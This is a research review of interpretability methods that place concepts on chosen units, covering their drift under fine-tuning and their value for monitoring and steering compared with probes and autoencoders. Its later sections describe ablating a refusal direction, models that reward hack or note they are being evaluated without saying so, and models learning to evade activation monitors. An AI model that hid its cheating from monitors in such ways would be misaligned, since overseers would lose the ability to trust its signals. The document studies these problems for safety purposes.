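In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero and collected the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".

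They tested each rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. This had to recover at least three quarters of the weight's effect, while restoring it only where the rule did not apply could recover at most a quarter. The rule could apply to no more than half of all tokens. The share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed reliably on ten new samples of text was:

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
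|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on varied text | 0.4% |

The first model comes from Gao and colleagues and the next two from Drori. Those two give the fairest comparison because they share the same architecture and training text. Sparse training made the weights considerably easier to describe, but no rule reliably described about 90 percent of the nonzero weights in the sparse model. Some of these weights may have a simple role that the rules can't express, because they test nearby tokens and not, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person.

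A unit with a simple name can also contain finer distinctions. One unit in the Python model responds mainly to numbers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found separate rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers among its nine nonzero incoming weights.

### Bridges to ordinary models

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever approach the efficiency of dense models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that having to train a special model is a downside, but the team accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

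As a partial remedy, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one. Maps called bridges translate activations between the two models before each attention and feed-forward block. Training requires the translations to be accurate and hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other, to reproduce the dense model's output.

They then changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark from "double" to "single" and translated this change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon. The bridge supplies a direction for steering the dense model, but it doesn't put the concept on one of that model's axes.

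Increasing the width while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the sparse models more capable and their circuits smaller. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe doing so as a challenge in their 2026 survey.

### Readable axes with contents nobody chose

An L1 penalty, a top-k rule and a limit on nonzero weights all treat the units in a layer alike, as Oskin's loss does, so a designer can't use them to make unit 17 represent "legal text". Someone has to look for that concept after training, and even the small model of Korznikov and colleagues has 40,960 feed-forward units to search.

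A concept may also have no single unit. Elhage and colleagues saw units split as SoLU models grew. A unit for hexadecimal numbers in a small model corresponded to separate units for particular hexadecimal characters in a larger one. "Legal text" might similarly split into contracts, statutes and court judgments, and a monitor would have to combine those units to cover the whole concept.

If a designer uses labels to put a concept on a chosen unit, sparsity can still help by keeping other concepts off that unit.

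### What one unit per concept costs

Forbidding superposition limits a layer with 1,000 units to 1,000 concepts, which should harm a network that benefits from representing more. Consistent with this, SoLU without the LayerNorm reduced performance, and did so more in larger models. The toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, which had 512 features, also fit this prediction. The more monosemantic networks had a slightly higher loss with 256 to 512 units and a slightly lower loss with more than 512.

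Wider layers can therefore make up for the lost capacity. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models to measure how much extra width this takes. If M is the number of feed-forward units divided by the width of the residual stream, and K is the number of units that may be active, the loss was roughly

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises this loss by about 3 percent, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. The sparse model needed eight times the width of an ordinary model to reach about the same loss, with 8,192 units per block instead of 1,024. It also has to calculate the inputs to all 8,192 units before picking the largest eight.

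Wider layers may also waste units. When Korznikov and colleagues doubled the width again and kept eight units active, 23 percent of the units almost never activated. They trained each model only once, and all the models were very small, so the formula may not apply to large language models.

Sparse experts could reduce the compute needed for extra width, because a router can skip most of a layer. Korznikov and colleagues point out that existing mixtures of experts often widen their feed-forward layers 8 to 64 times without a proportional increase in compute. But they did not combine experts with their top-k rule, and skipped units still take up memory.

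A designer who needs to control only a few concepts can leave the rest of the network in superposition. Reserving one coordinate takes about 0.02 percent of a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Fraser did something similar on a small scale by anchoring red in a transformer, with almost no effect on its accuracy. This option uses by far the least capacity, but the designer needs labels for the reserved concepts and a way to keep other concepts off their axes. Cloud and colleagues had no such way, and other states joined California on its coordinate.

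## What keeps a concept on its axis when training continues

Reserving a coordinate for a concept is useful only while the concept stays there and other concepts stay off it. Developers usually train a model further after its main training, for example to follow instructions, and this later training may leave out the labels and penalties that placed the concept there.

Further training can move a concept off its axis, or the concept can stay while the axis comes to represent other concepts too. Suppose concept A alone gives the activation vector (1, 0). If further training changes this to (0.87, 0.5), A has moved 30 degrees off its axis. If A still gives (1, 0) but a new concept, C, gives (0.6, 0.8), unit 1 now responds to both concepts.

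To detect movement, one can subtract the average activations for labelled examples without A from the average for examples with A, and take the cosine between the difference and the axis. This cosine is 0.87 in the first case and 1 in the second. To detect new content, one has to read unit 1 on inputs that lack A, where C now produces 0.6. Ablating unit 1 can reveal either change, because it leaves part of A behind in the first case and damages C in the second. A new probe on the whole layer can find A in both cases, so it detects neither change. Ablation revealed cyan on red's axis in the first autoencoders of Fraser and Wielopolski.

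Task accuracy also doesn't show whether a concept has stayed on its axis. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) randomly rotated the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, and found that the number of different concepts matching a unit fell by 80 percent. But when the researchers retrained the layers above, accuracy reached 51.7 percent with the rotation and 51.9 percent without it.

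### Why the task loss does not oppose a rotation

When only a weight matrix follows a layer, rotating the layer and reversing the rotation in that matrix leaves the outputs, and so the loss, unchanged. Let θ(α) stand for all the network's weights after a rotation by the angle α:

L(θ(α)) = L(θ(0)) for every α, so ∇L · dθ/dα = 0

The gradient therefore has no component in the direction of the rotation. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives this for symmetries of the loss in general, and the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) includes the same result.

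Suppose a network has an input of 1 and two hidden units, with incoming weights u and outgoing weights w both equal to (1, 0). Its output is 1 but should be 2. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is (−1, 0) for both u and w. Rotating the two vectors would first move them along (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the gradient. After a rotation by 30 degrees, both gradients are (−0.87, −0.5) and the rotation continues along (−0.5, 0.87). These directions are also perpendicular, so the gradient does not turn the weights back toward axis 1.

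Noise from stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can then rotate the hidden layer. SGD estimates each gradient from a few examples, so its steps vary at random even when the network can't improve. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) analyzes the effect in a linear network. Random steps push the weights slightly away from the set of best solutions, and the loss pulls them back. But while the weights are displaced, the gradient also has a small sideways component, which rotates the hidden layer a little. Nothing reverses these rotations, so they add up to a random walk, while the network performs its task as well as before. The drift was slower for an input that the network saw more often, which suggests that rare concepts may be less stable than common ones.

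Data that the network has learned to ignore makes the drift faster, as Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, showed for four networks with different learning rules. In the simplest one, suppose the inputs have n dimensions, of which the network represents m. If the represented dimensions have variance 1 and the ignored ones have variance λ, any two represented directions rotate into each other at the rate

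D = (η³/8) × (n − m) × λ²/(1 − λ)

where η is the learning rate and D measures how quickly the squared angle grows. Going from 20 ignored dimensions to 50 makes the drift 2.5 times as fast, and raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 makes it 5.3 times as fast. Halving the learning rate divides it by eight. These are linear networks that kept learning at a constant rate long after they had mastered the task. Developers of large models usually lower the learning rate during training, which should slow this kind of drift considerably.

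Adam can rotate a layer even without noise. Suppose u and w in the example are both (1, 0.01), about 0.6 degrees from axis 1. Gradient descent lengthens them without turning them. Adam's first step changes both coordinates by the same amount, so a step of 0.1 gives (1.1, 0.11), which is 5.7 degrees from the axis. Adam's general tendency toward axes therefore doesn't guarantee that it keeps a particular concept on one.

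New data can cause larger changes, since the network has to learn something new and the task loss still doesn't determine the layer's orientation. Koh and colleagues note that joint training of a concept bottleneck can refine the model's version of the concepts to improve its predictions. If the bottleneck passes raw scores to a linear output layer and a developer later fine-tunes the model on the task alone, no loss ties the scores to their labels, and the encoder's last matrix and the output layer can rotate together without changing the task loss.

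### What holds a concept in place

There are several ways to resist these changes, and most of them work better against movement than against new content:

| Mechanism | Resists movement off the axis? | Keeps other content off the axis? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor penalty that stays on | Yes | Only with an added repulsion penalty |
| Nonlinearity on each unit | Yes, if the rotation would harm the task | No |
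| Freezing all weights up to the layer | Completely | Stops new learning, but unfamiliar inputs can still activate the unit |
| Gradient mask | Between reserved and other units, if the forward pass also separates them | Only content from data that the mask keeps away |

An anchor penalty of 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between a concept and its axis, has a gradient of sin θ. The gradient is zero on the axis and 0.5 at 30 degrees, so the pull back grows as the concept moves away. The concept therefore fluctuates slightly around its axis, where it would otherwise drift in an unlimited random walk. However, the developer needs labelled examples of the concept in the new training data, and the pull disappears once the penalty is turned off.

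A nonlinearity such as ReLU can help keep concepts on their axes without labels, because most rotations change the network's outputs and so the task loss opposes them. But it can't stop a unit from learning a different concept if that helps with the new task, and it doesn't guarantee that units match nameable concepts to begin with. Network Dissection found that far fewer units matched a concept when AlexNet had batch normalisation. The paper suggests that normalisation may make it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training.

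Freezing only the weights that feed the assigned unit isn't enough to keep the concept there, because earlier layers can still change the inputs to those weights. Freezing everything up to the unit fixes its response to every input, but also prevents those layers from adapting. Later layers can still learn not to use the unit's output.

A gradient mask alone doesn't change the loss, but Shilov and colleagues also set the reserved units to zero on some of the ordinary data. This penalizes any rotation that moves ordinary knowledge into those units, because the model would then do worse on that data. Within the reserved block, the masks are the same for every unit, and only the nonlinearity favours one axis over another.

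### Further training after a concept has been placed

Few experiments directly test what keeps a concept on its axis when training continues. The best evidence for a single axis comes from Fraser and Wielopolski's second model, where the penalty that kept other colours off red's axis fell almost to zero halfway through training. At the end of training, ablating the axis still removed red and spared cyan, so other colours had stayed off the axis for 750 steps with little penalty. But the anchor penalty was still on, the data hadn't changed, and the model was the best of 60 runs by their selection criteria.

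Among language models, the closest case is Steerling-8B, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. After mid-training on a mixture with extra code and mathematics, its named concepts matched their names about as well as before and overlapped less with the unnamed ones. Later instruction tuning left the match intact but increased the overlap, so the directions kept their meaning while other parts of the model came to carry related information.

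Shilov et al. and Roland et al. fine-tuned their models only after deleting the reserved units or turning off the modules. Their results show how slowly a model relearns what it has lost, but not whether knowledge would stay in its assigned place if training continued with the units or modules intact. The gradients that Shilov et al. measured with the masks off suggest that new Spanish text would mainly change the reserved weights, but the team didn't continue training to check.

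No one seems to have published a test of how fine-tuning affects the units of a concept bottleneck in an image model. The main experiments on concept whitening, interchange intervention training and disentanglement losses also stop once the concepts are in place, as do the experiments on the California coordinate and Oskin's prescribed axes.

### What fine-tuning does to ordinary features

Researchers have studied ordinary features, which nobody placed, much more thoroughly than placed ones. Network Dissection labelled each unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with the concept it matched best, then fine-tuned the network on a different task. Of 256 units, 139 kept their label when the network went from recognising objects to recognising scenes, and 135 did in the other direction. One unit changed from white dogs to waterfalls. For most of the 117 units that changed in the first experiment,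 the old and new concepts looked alike in some way, such as shape (47 units) or texture (31 units).

All of these units had a nonlinearity, which didn't stop new data from changing their roles. The test can't fully separate the two kinds of change, though. A unit that keeps the same best label may also have come to encode other content, and when a label changes, the old concept may have moved to another unit or disappeared.

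In language models, activations can look stable while individual features change. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, using 2,000 examples for three of them and 50 for the fourth. The cosine similarity between a token's activations before and after fine-tuning stayed at 0.96 or higher. Chopra then passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. After fine-tuning on logical inference between sentences, the cosine similarity between the two sets of feature activations was 0.874 in layer 7 but only 0.557 in layer 22.

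Both results can be true. For example, if an activation vector changes from (10, 1) to (10, −1), the second coordinate has reversed, but the cosine between the two vectors is still 0.98. A high cosine for the whole vector is therefore poor evidence that a concept on one coordinate has survived. The drop in the autoencoder's features doesn't prove that concepts moved either, because a feature switches on only above a threshold, and a small change can move it across that threshold.

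In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found evidence that existing directions come to respond to different inputs. They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them to those models' chat versions. The autoencoders reconstructed the chat models' activations only 7 to 9 percent worse than the base models'. But on tokens where the two versions' activations differed most, only 10 to 50 percent of the features active in either version were active in both.

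They also studied how Gemma 2 2B refuses harmful requests. They took the 64 features that responded most selectively to such requests in the chat model and combined them to approximate the direction that controls refusal. Removing it lowered the share of safe answers from 100 to about 10 percent. When they chose the features using the base model's activations instead, the share fell only to about 70 percent. Just five features were in both sets, so fine-tuning had apparently given existing directions a new role. But the combination matched the true refusal direction with a cosine of only 0.51, so the model may also have learned something that the old features don't describe.

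Other work finds that autoencoders usually still work after fine-tuning. *SAE-FD* (2026) fine-tuned a model on eight tasks in turn, and the cosine similarity between its activations and a frozen autoencoder's reconstructions stayed above 0.96. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports an exception, the first version of Gemma 2B. Good reconstruction shows that the old dictionary still covers the activations, but not that each entry still means the same thing. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe or autoencoder trained at one checkpoint works less well at another, although feature directions eventually stabilise during pretraining.

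The changes also seem to depend on the subject of the new data. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned a model on mathematics and ranked its features by how much they had changed. Setting the most changed features to zero quickly destroyed the model's mathematical ability, while zeroing random features did little harm. If placed concepts behave similarly, fine-tuning on medical text would be more likely to disrupt a "medicine" axis than a "legal text" axis.

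### Does early placement last longer?

Fraser and Wielopolski argue for placing concepts early because networks become harder to reshape as training proceeds. They cite research on critical learning periods, which began with *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017). As Barez and colleagues summarise its main finding, poor data early in training causes permanent deficits, while equally poor data later does not. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found that the effect depends mainly on the network's depth and the structure of the data. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) tries to identify when such a period occurs, partly so that developers can limit strong regularisation to early training.

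This supports applying anchors early, but it doesn't show that they will last. The experiments measure what a network can learn after early damage, not which units carry a concept. A network may be slow to recover a missing ability while its representations are still free to rotate, since rotation doesn't affect its abilities.

Another result has the same limitation. Barez and colleagues describe experiments that copy a partly trained network and continue training the copies with different noise. If the copying happens late enough in training, averaging the copies' weights gives a network that works about as well as either copy. This suggests that the solution has settled, but it can't rule out a sizeable rotation. If one copy's two-unit linear layer has turned by 30 degrees relative to the other's, the averaged network's output shrinks by only 7 percent.

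### What changes as models grow

A larger model has more room per concept, so a new concept that settles in a random direction overlaps much less with a reserved axis. The cosine between the two is typically about 0.125 in a layer with 64 units and 0.016 in a layer with 4,096. But a larger model also has more directions in which a concept can drift. In Pashakhanloo's linear networks, a representation's total drift is the sum of its rotations towards every other represented direction. If each pair rotated at the same rate, a representation would drift about ten times as fast with 300 such directions as with 30.

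Larger models also store more concepts, which use up some of the extra width. If the number of equally strong, randomly placed concepts grows in proportion to the width, their combined squared contribution to an axis stays the same. Network Dissection reports that tripling the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, from 256 to 768, changed accuracy by only about half a percentage point, but many more concepts had a matching unit.

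Finally, a larger model has more layers, attention heads and feed-forward units that could hold a copy of the concept outside its assigned unit. The results of Shilov and colleagues and of Roland and colleagues are encouraging, since separation held or improved as their models grew, even though Shilov and colleagues kept the number of reserved units fixed. But both teams used masks throughout training and measured whole domains in blocks of units, so their results don't show whether a large model would copy a single concept outside its assigned axis. Ablation would fail if the model used even one such copy.

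## Monitoring and control, compared with directions found after training

Placing a concept takes planning, labels and control over a model's training. Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors work on a finished model, and a researcher can use them for a new concept at any time. Placing a concept is therefore worth the extra work only if the known axis allows better monitoring or better control than these tools do.

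No published benchmark seems to compare all the post-hoc methods with an axis placed during training. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the main post-hoc methods on 500 concepts, but only in models without placed axes. The evidence for or against a placed axis therefore comes from smaller tests and from what the post-hoc results imply.

### Detecting a concept

Wu and colleagues used two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each concept had 144 training examples, and half of these were responses that another language model had written to include the concept. The test set included misleading examples, such as a related word used in a different sense. The steering score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, each from 0 to 2, for how well the text expresses the concept, how well it follows the user's instruction and how fluent it is.

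| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder unit, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder unit, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
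| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

The difference in means is the average activation vector for examples with the concept minus the average for examples without it.

In the two autoencoder rows, units chosen by their published descriptions were poor detectors, while units chosen with labels were good ones. A known axis removes the need to search for a concept, but here 144 labeled examples, generated for less than a cent, were enough to find good units. Real labels for a rare or subtle concept would cost more. The benchmark is also fairly easy, since counting words worked almost as well as a probe. It can't show how well these methods would detect a concept such as deception, which has no characteristic vocabulary.

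The assigned axis is one of the directions a linear probe can use. With enough labels, the best probe on the same layer and the same kind of data therefore does at least as well as reading the axis. In the earlier example, where concept A gives (1, 0) and concept C gives (0.6, 0.8), reading only unit 1 may give a false alarm for A when C is present. A probe that subtracts 0.75 times unit 2 from unit 1 outputs 1 for A and 0 for C.

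False alarms matter most when a concept is rare. If 100 of 10,000 passages contain the concept, a detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest raises 585 alarms. Only 15 percent of those alarms are real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9 percent for half the alarms to be real. Wu and colleagues repeated their test with about 1 percent positive examples, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed.

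Placing a concept can still improve detection by changing what the layer contains. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, the concept units made about a third as many errors as linear probes on a standard network, although labels shared by a whole species made that task easier. A placed axis generally needs more labels than a probe and needs them earlier. Anchoring red took only 83 labels, but on a very small set of colours. A placed axis saves almost no computation when the model runs, because a probe adds only a few thousand multiplications per token.

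Post-hoc directions can also work on data unlike their training examples. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut, such as copying a solution from memory when told to solve the problem itself. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, took a difference in means from simple synthetic code examples and found a direction that accompanies this behaviour in large open models. Its probes generalised well beyond their training data and caught cases missed by a language model that read the written reasoning. No comparable test of a placed concept seems to exist.

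Some units in ordinarily trained models are useful detectors, even when chosen without labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose feed-forward units by looking at the passages that activate them and what they add to the output. These units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. A designer who wants only a rough monitor for a common concept may therefore find a suitable axis in a model trained without assigning concepts to axes.

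### A good detector can be a poor control

In AxBench, the linear probe was almost the best detector but one of the worst steering methods, probably because probes can pick up patterns that later layers hardly use.

ReFT-r1 did much better by training one direction, w, for both monitoring and control while the model stayed frozen. It scores the concept at each token by taking the dot product of w and the activation vector and setting negative values to zero. To steer, it averages the k largest scores in the passage and adds w times that average to the activation at every token. With k = 2 and scores of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, it adds 2w. Training adjusts w to make the steered model more likely to write the responses that contain the concept, and a penalty shrinks the scores outside the top k.

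A loss that only matches a unit to its labels resembles the training of a probe, so it may produce the same weakness. But a placed axis has an extra advantage, because the designer can train the later layers to respond to it. Steering worked better in Steerling-8B after the model was trained with its concepts' directions, but its scores can't be compared with those in AxBench because they come from different concepts and ratings.

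Every method made the model worse at following instructions as Wu and colleagues increased the steering strength. Prompting gave the best overall results, so an axis meant only to add a topic to the text has a strong baseline to beat. An axis is more useful when a prompt is unreliable, such as when an operator wants to suppress a concept that a user is trying to bring out.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders. They matched an autoencoder's units to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A unit matched "baseball" if it was active on a large enough share of the words in posts with that tag and seldom reached that share in other posts. Steering with the best-matched units came close to the LoRA score for several of the sites but still trailed prompting.

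This shows that some autoencoder units are good controls and that bad descriptions had hidden them. But Jørgensen and Hansen tested the concepts that the autoencoder represented best. An operator usually starts with a concept and needs a unit for it, which is the problem a placed axis is supposed to solve. Ordinary units are also an alternative to placed axes, since Shone and Dunlap found that the vectors these units add to the residual stream steer about as well as trained methods.

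### What ablation leaves behind

Removing a concept is harder than adding it, because an operator has to find everything that carries it. Suppose a concept raises a token's logit from 0 to 5, adding 2 through its assigned axis and 3 through other units. Ablating the axis removes only 40 percent of that effect, even though the axis could still be a perfect monitor for the concept. The output may change even less. If the only alternative token has a logit of 0, the first token's probability falls from 99.3 to 95.3 percent.

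The operator could push the axis below zero to compensate. If the unit's normal value is 1 and its weight is 2, setting it to −1.5 contributes −3, which cancels the rest of the total only when the other units contribute exactly 3. On an input where they contribute 1, the total is −2, and the model is less likely to produce the token than it would be if the concept were absent.

Ablating a direction found after training can remove more of a concept's effect than ablating its assigned axis. For example, the other 3 might come from a single unit in the same layer, so that the concept gives (1, 1.5) and both units have an outgoing weight of 2. The difference in means then points along (1, 1.5), and subtracting each activation vector's component in that direction removes the whole effect. The subtraction also damages other concepts. A concept that lies on axis 2 alone, at (0, 1), becomes (−0.46,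 0.31), whereas ablating axis 1 would have left it intact. If the remaining 3 instead reaches the output by a route that avoids both units, neither intervention removes it.

In real models, there can be many other units. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* identifies about 5 percent of a language model's units as responsible for safe behaviour, and replacing only these units' activations restored over 90 percent of the safety performance. In a model with 300,000 feed-forward units, 5 percent would be 15,000. Training would have to gather a behaviour like this onto one axis and keep the other units from relearning it.

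Training in advance nevertheless has its clearest advantage in removal. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Models trained with selective gradient masking or GRAM resisted relearning much better than models treated with post-hoc methods, although both training methods reserve large blocks of units for whole domains. For a single axis, the best evidence of selective deletion is still the removal of red from a small autoencoder.

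### When the best direction depends on the context

Even an axis that carries the whole concept may not have the same effect everywhere. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small step v in activation space into three factors:

change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

Here r is 1 for every token that expresses the concept and 0 for all others, and Jv lists how much the step changes each token's logit. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The factors have names:

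- Capacity, σ(Jv), measures how strongly the output reacts to the step at all.
- Responsiveness, σ(r), is low when the concept's tokens are very unlikely or already almost certain.
- Alignment, Corr(r, Jv), measures whether the step favours the concept's tokens over others. (It is unrelated to axis alignment.)

In a context where cooking words have a total probability of 0.2, a step might raise their logits equally and leave all other logits unchanged. Per unit of logit, capacity and responsiveness are then both √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 and alignment is 1, so the probability of a cooking word grows at a rate of 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.16. If cooking words have a total probability of only 0.001, the rate falls to about 0.001. If later layers turn the same step into a boost for all the other words, alignment is −1 and the step makes cooking words less likely.

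Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Steering had 84 percent less effect when capacity was low and 95 percent less when responsiveness was low, and low alignment could reverse the effect. They also calculated the direction that would best promote a concept's words in each context. For the same concept in two contexts, these directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers. They were more alike in later layers, but their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 for most of the models. When a direction taken from one context was used in another, its alignment was at most 40 percent of that of the best direction there.

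This is a serious problem for control through a single axis, but doesn't rule it out. If many directions have a cosine of 0.2 with each other, their average has a cosine of about 0.45 with each, so one fixed direction can be a fair compromise. Some variation is also desirable, because a cooking direction should promote "oven" after "she put the bread in the" and "cook" after "he began to".

Training might be able to make the model use one axis consistently. In a language model where only a matrix separates the concept units from the output, as in the design of Sun and colleagues, changing a unit shifts each token's logit by the same amount in every context. But these units come too late in the computation to affect the model's earlier steps. For an axis in a middle layer, the designer could intervene on it in many contexts during training and penalise the model whenever the output fails to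 change as intended. Swap losses and Steerling-8B's steering practice both work roughly like this. This remedy is plausible, but Shafran and Geva tested only ordinary models, and nobody seems to have measured the three factors for a placed axis.

Training is less likely to overcome low responsiveness. As long as steered text remained fluent, about 94.5 percent of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5 percent. Steering along an axis can shift the choice between plausible words, but making an implausible word likely takes a much larger push, which tends to degrade the text.

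Directions found after training can also be made to steer better. Shafran and Geva averaged the output's sensitivity over many contexts, kept the 128 directions with the highest capacity and trained linear probes using only those directions. The median improvement in steering over ordinary probes was 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. However, the new probes often did no better than a simple difference in means, so the method mainly corrects a weakness of probes. Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) likewise reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer a model.

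### Adding named concepts to a sparse autoencoder

Better steering methods don't help if the autoencoder's dictionary lacks the concept an operator wants to control. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (CVPR 2026), Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues examined an autoencoder with 65,536 units trained on the activations of CLIP's image encoder. It had units for 96 percent of the 1,197 concepts in one standard list, but for only 55 percent of a list of 7,827 concepts related to its own training images.

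They also scored every unit for how well it matched a nameable concept and how well it steered a model that describes images. Only 19 percent of the units were above average on both. That figure doesn't show how many units are good enough to use, because the thresholds were simply the averages. The weak relationship between the two scores is more informative. Of the units that were easy to interpret, 49 percent were above average for steering, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

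Their hybrid, CB-SAE, deletes the units with the lowest combined scores, freezes the others and trains a small concept layer beside them, with one unit for each requested concept that the frozen units lack. One loss restores reconstruction accuracy, another trains each new unit to match CLIP's prediction of whether the concept is in the image, and a third promotes steerability. On average, interpretability rose by 32.1 percent and steerability by 14.5 percent. The interpretability score also relies on a vision-language model, so part of that gain may reflect agreement between similar models. Kulkarni and colleagues describe AlignSAE, developed independently, as a similar method for text.

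For many operators this is a sensible compromise, since they get a known unit for a chosen concept without retraining the model. But the known axis belongs to the autoencoder, and the model has never learned to route the concept through it. Control can therefore weaken when the model also represents the concept elsewhere or when the context changes, as it can for any direction found after training.

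### Training on internal signals

Developers increasingly want monitors that read activations, because a model's written reasoning may not reveal enough. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand models completely to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that more of a model's thinking may happen without appearing in its output. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already builds some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move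 towards practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

A developer may want to use the readings of such monitors in training. Whether this is wise depends on what the loss rewards. A label loss rewards accurate readings, including high ones when the concept is present. A loss can also penalise high readings themselves, for example on a "cheating" unit in order to train a model not to cheat. Training can then reduce the loss by making the model cheat less, or by moving the same information elsewhere in the network.

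A two-unit network shows how the second outcome can arise. Its output is the sum of the units and should be 1, and unit 1 is the gauge. The network starts at (1, 0). A penalty on the square of unit 1 pulls that unit down, and the task loss pushes both units up when their sum falls below 1. Training ends at (0, 1), where both losses are zero. The gauge now reads 0, but the output is still 1. A label loss with a target of 1 for unit 1 would have kept the network at (1, 0).

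*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a 2026 essay on Philipp Dubach's website, warns that this kind of evasion could affect natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). In these, one language model turns an activation vector into a text description and another rebuilds the vector from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the autoencoders revealed cases where the model represented that it was being evaluated but didn't write this. The essay argues that rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions would encourage it to satisfy the reader, which would make the audit less useful. The danger is real but depends on the monitor. In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), language models learned to evade monitors that take a mean or median over tokens,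 while attention probes and monitors that take the maximum still worked.

By contrast, Guide Labs and Fraser and Wielopolski argue for training models so that chosen concepts can be read from chosen units or directions. Their losses match those units or directions to labels and do not penalise a model for having a concept, so the sceptics' warning doesn't apply to them directly. Goodfire takes a middle position. It proposes using probe readings to pause runs and to find and repair tasks that encourage cheating, without including the readings in the loss. This makes training less likely to hide the signal. Some pressure may remain, because a developer who repeatedly discards runs with high readings also selects for models whose cheating the probe misses.

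If later reinforcement learning penalises a model whenever its "cheating" unit is high, the reward acts on the reading itself, however carefully earlier training matched that unit to labels. In a language model, the information could then move into the side channel or the residual. A probe has a practical advantage here because a developer can keep it out of training altogether, or fit a new one to fresh labels afterwards and compare its readings with the assigned axis. If the new probe detects the concept on inputs where the axis reads zero, the concept may have moved off that axis.
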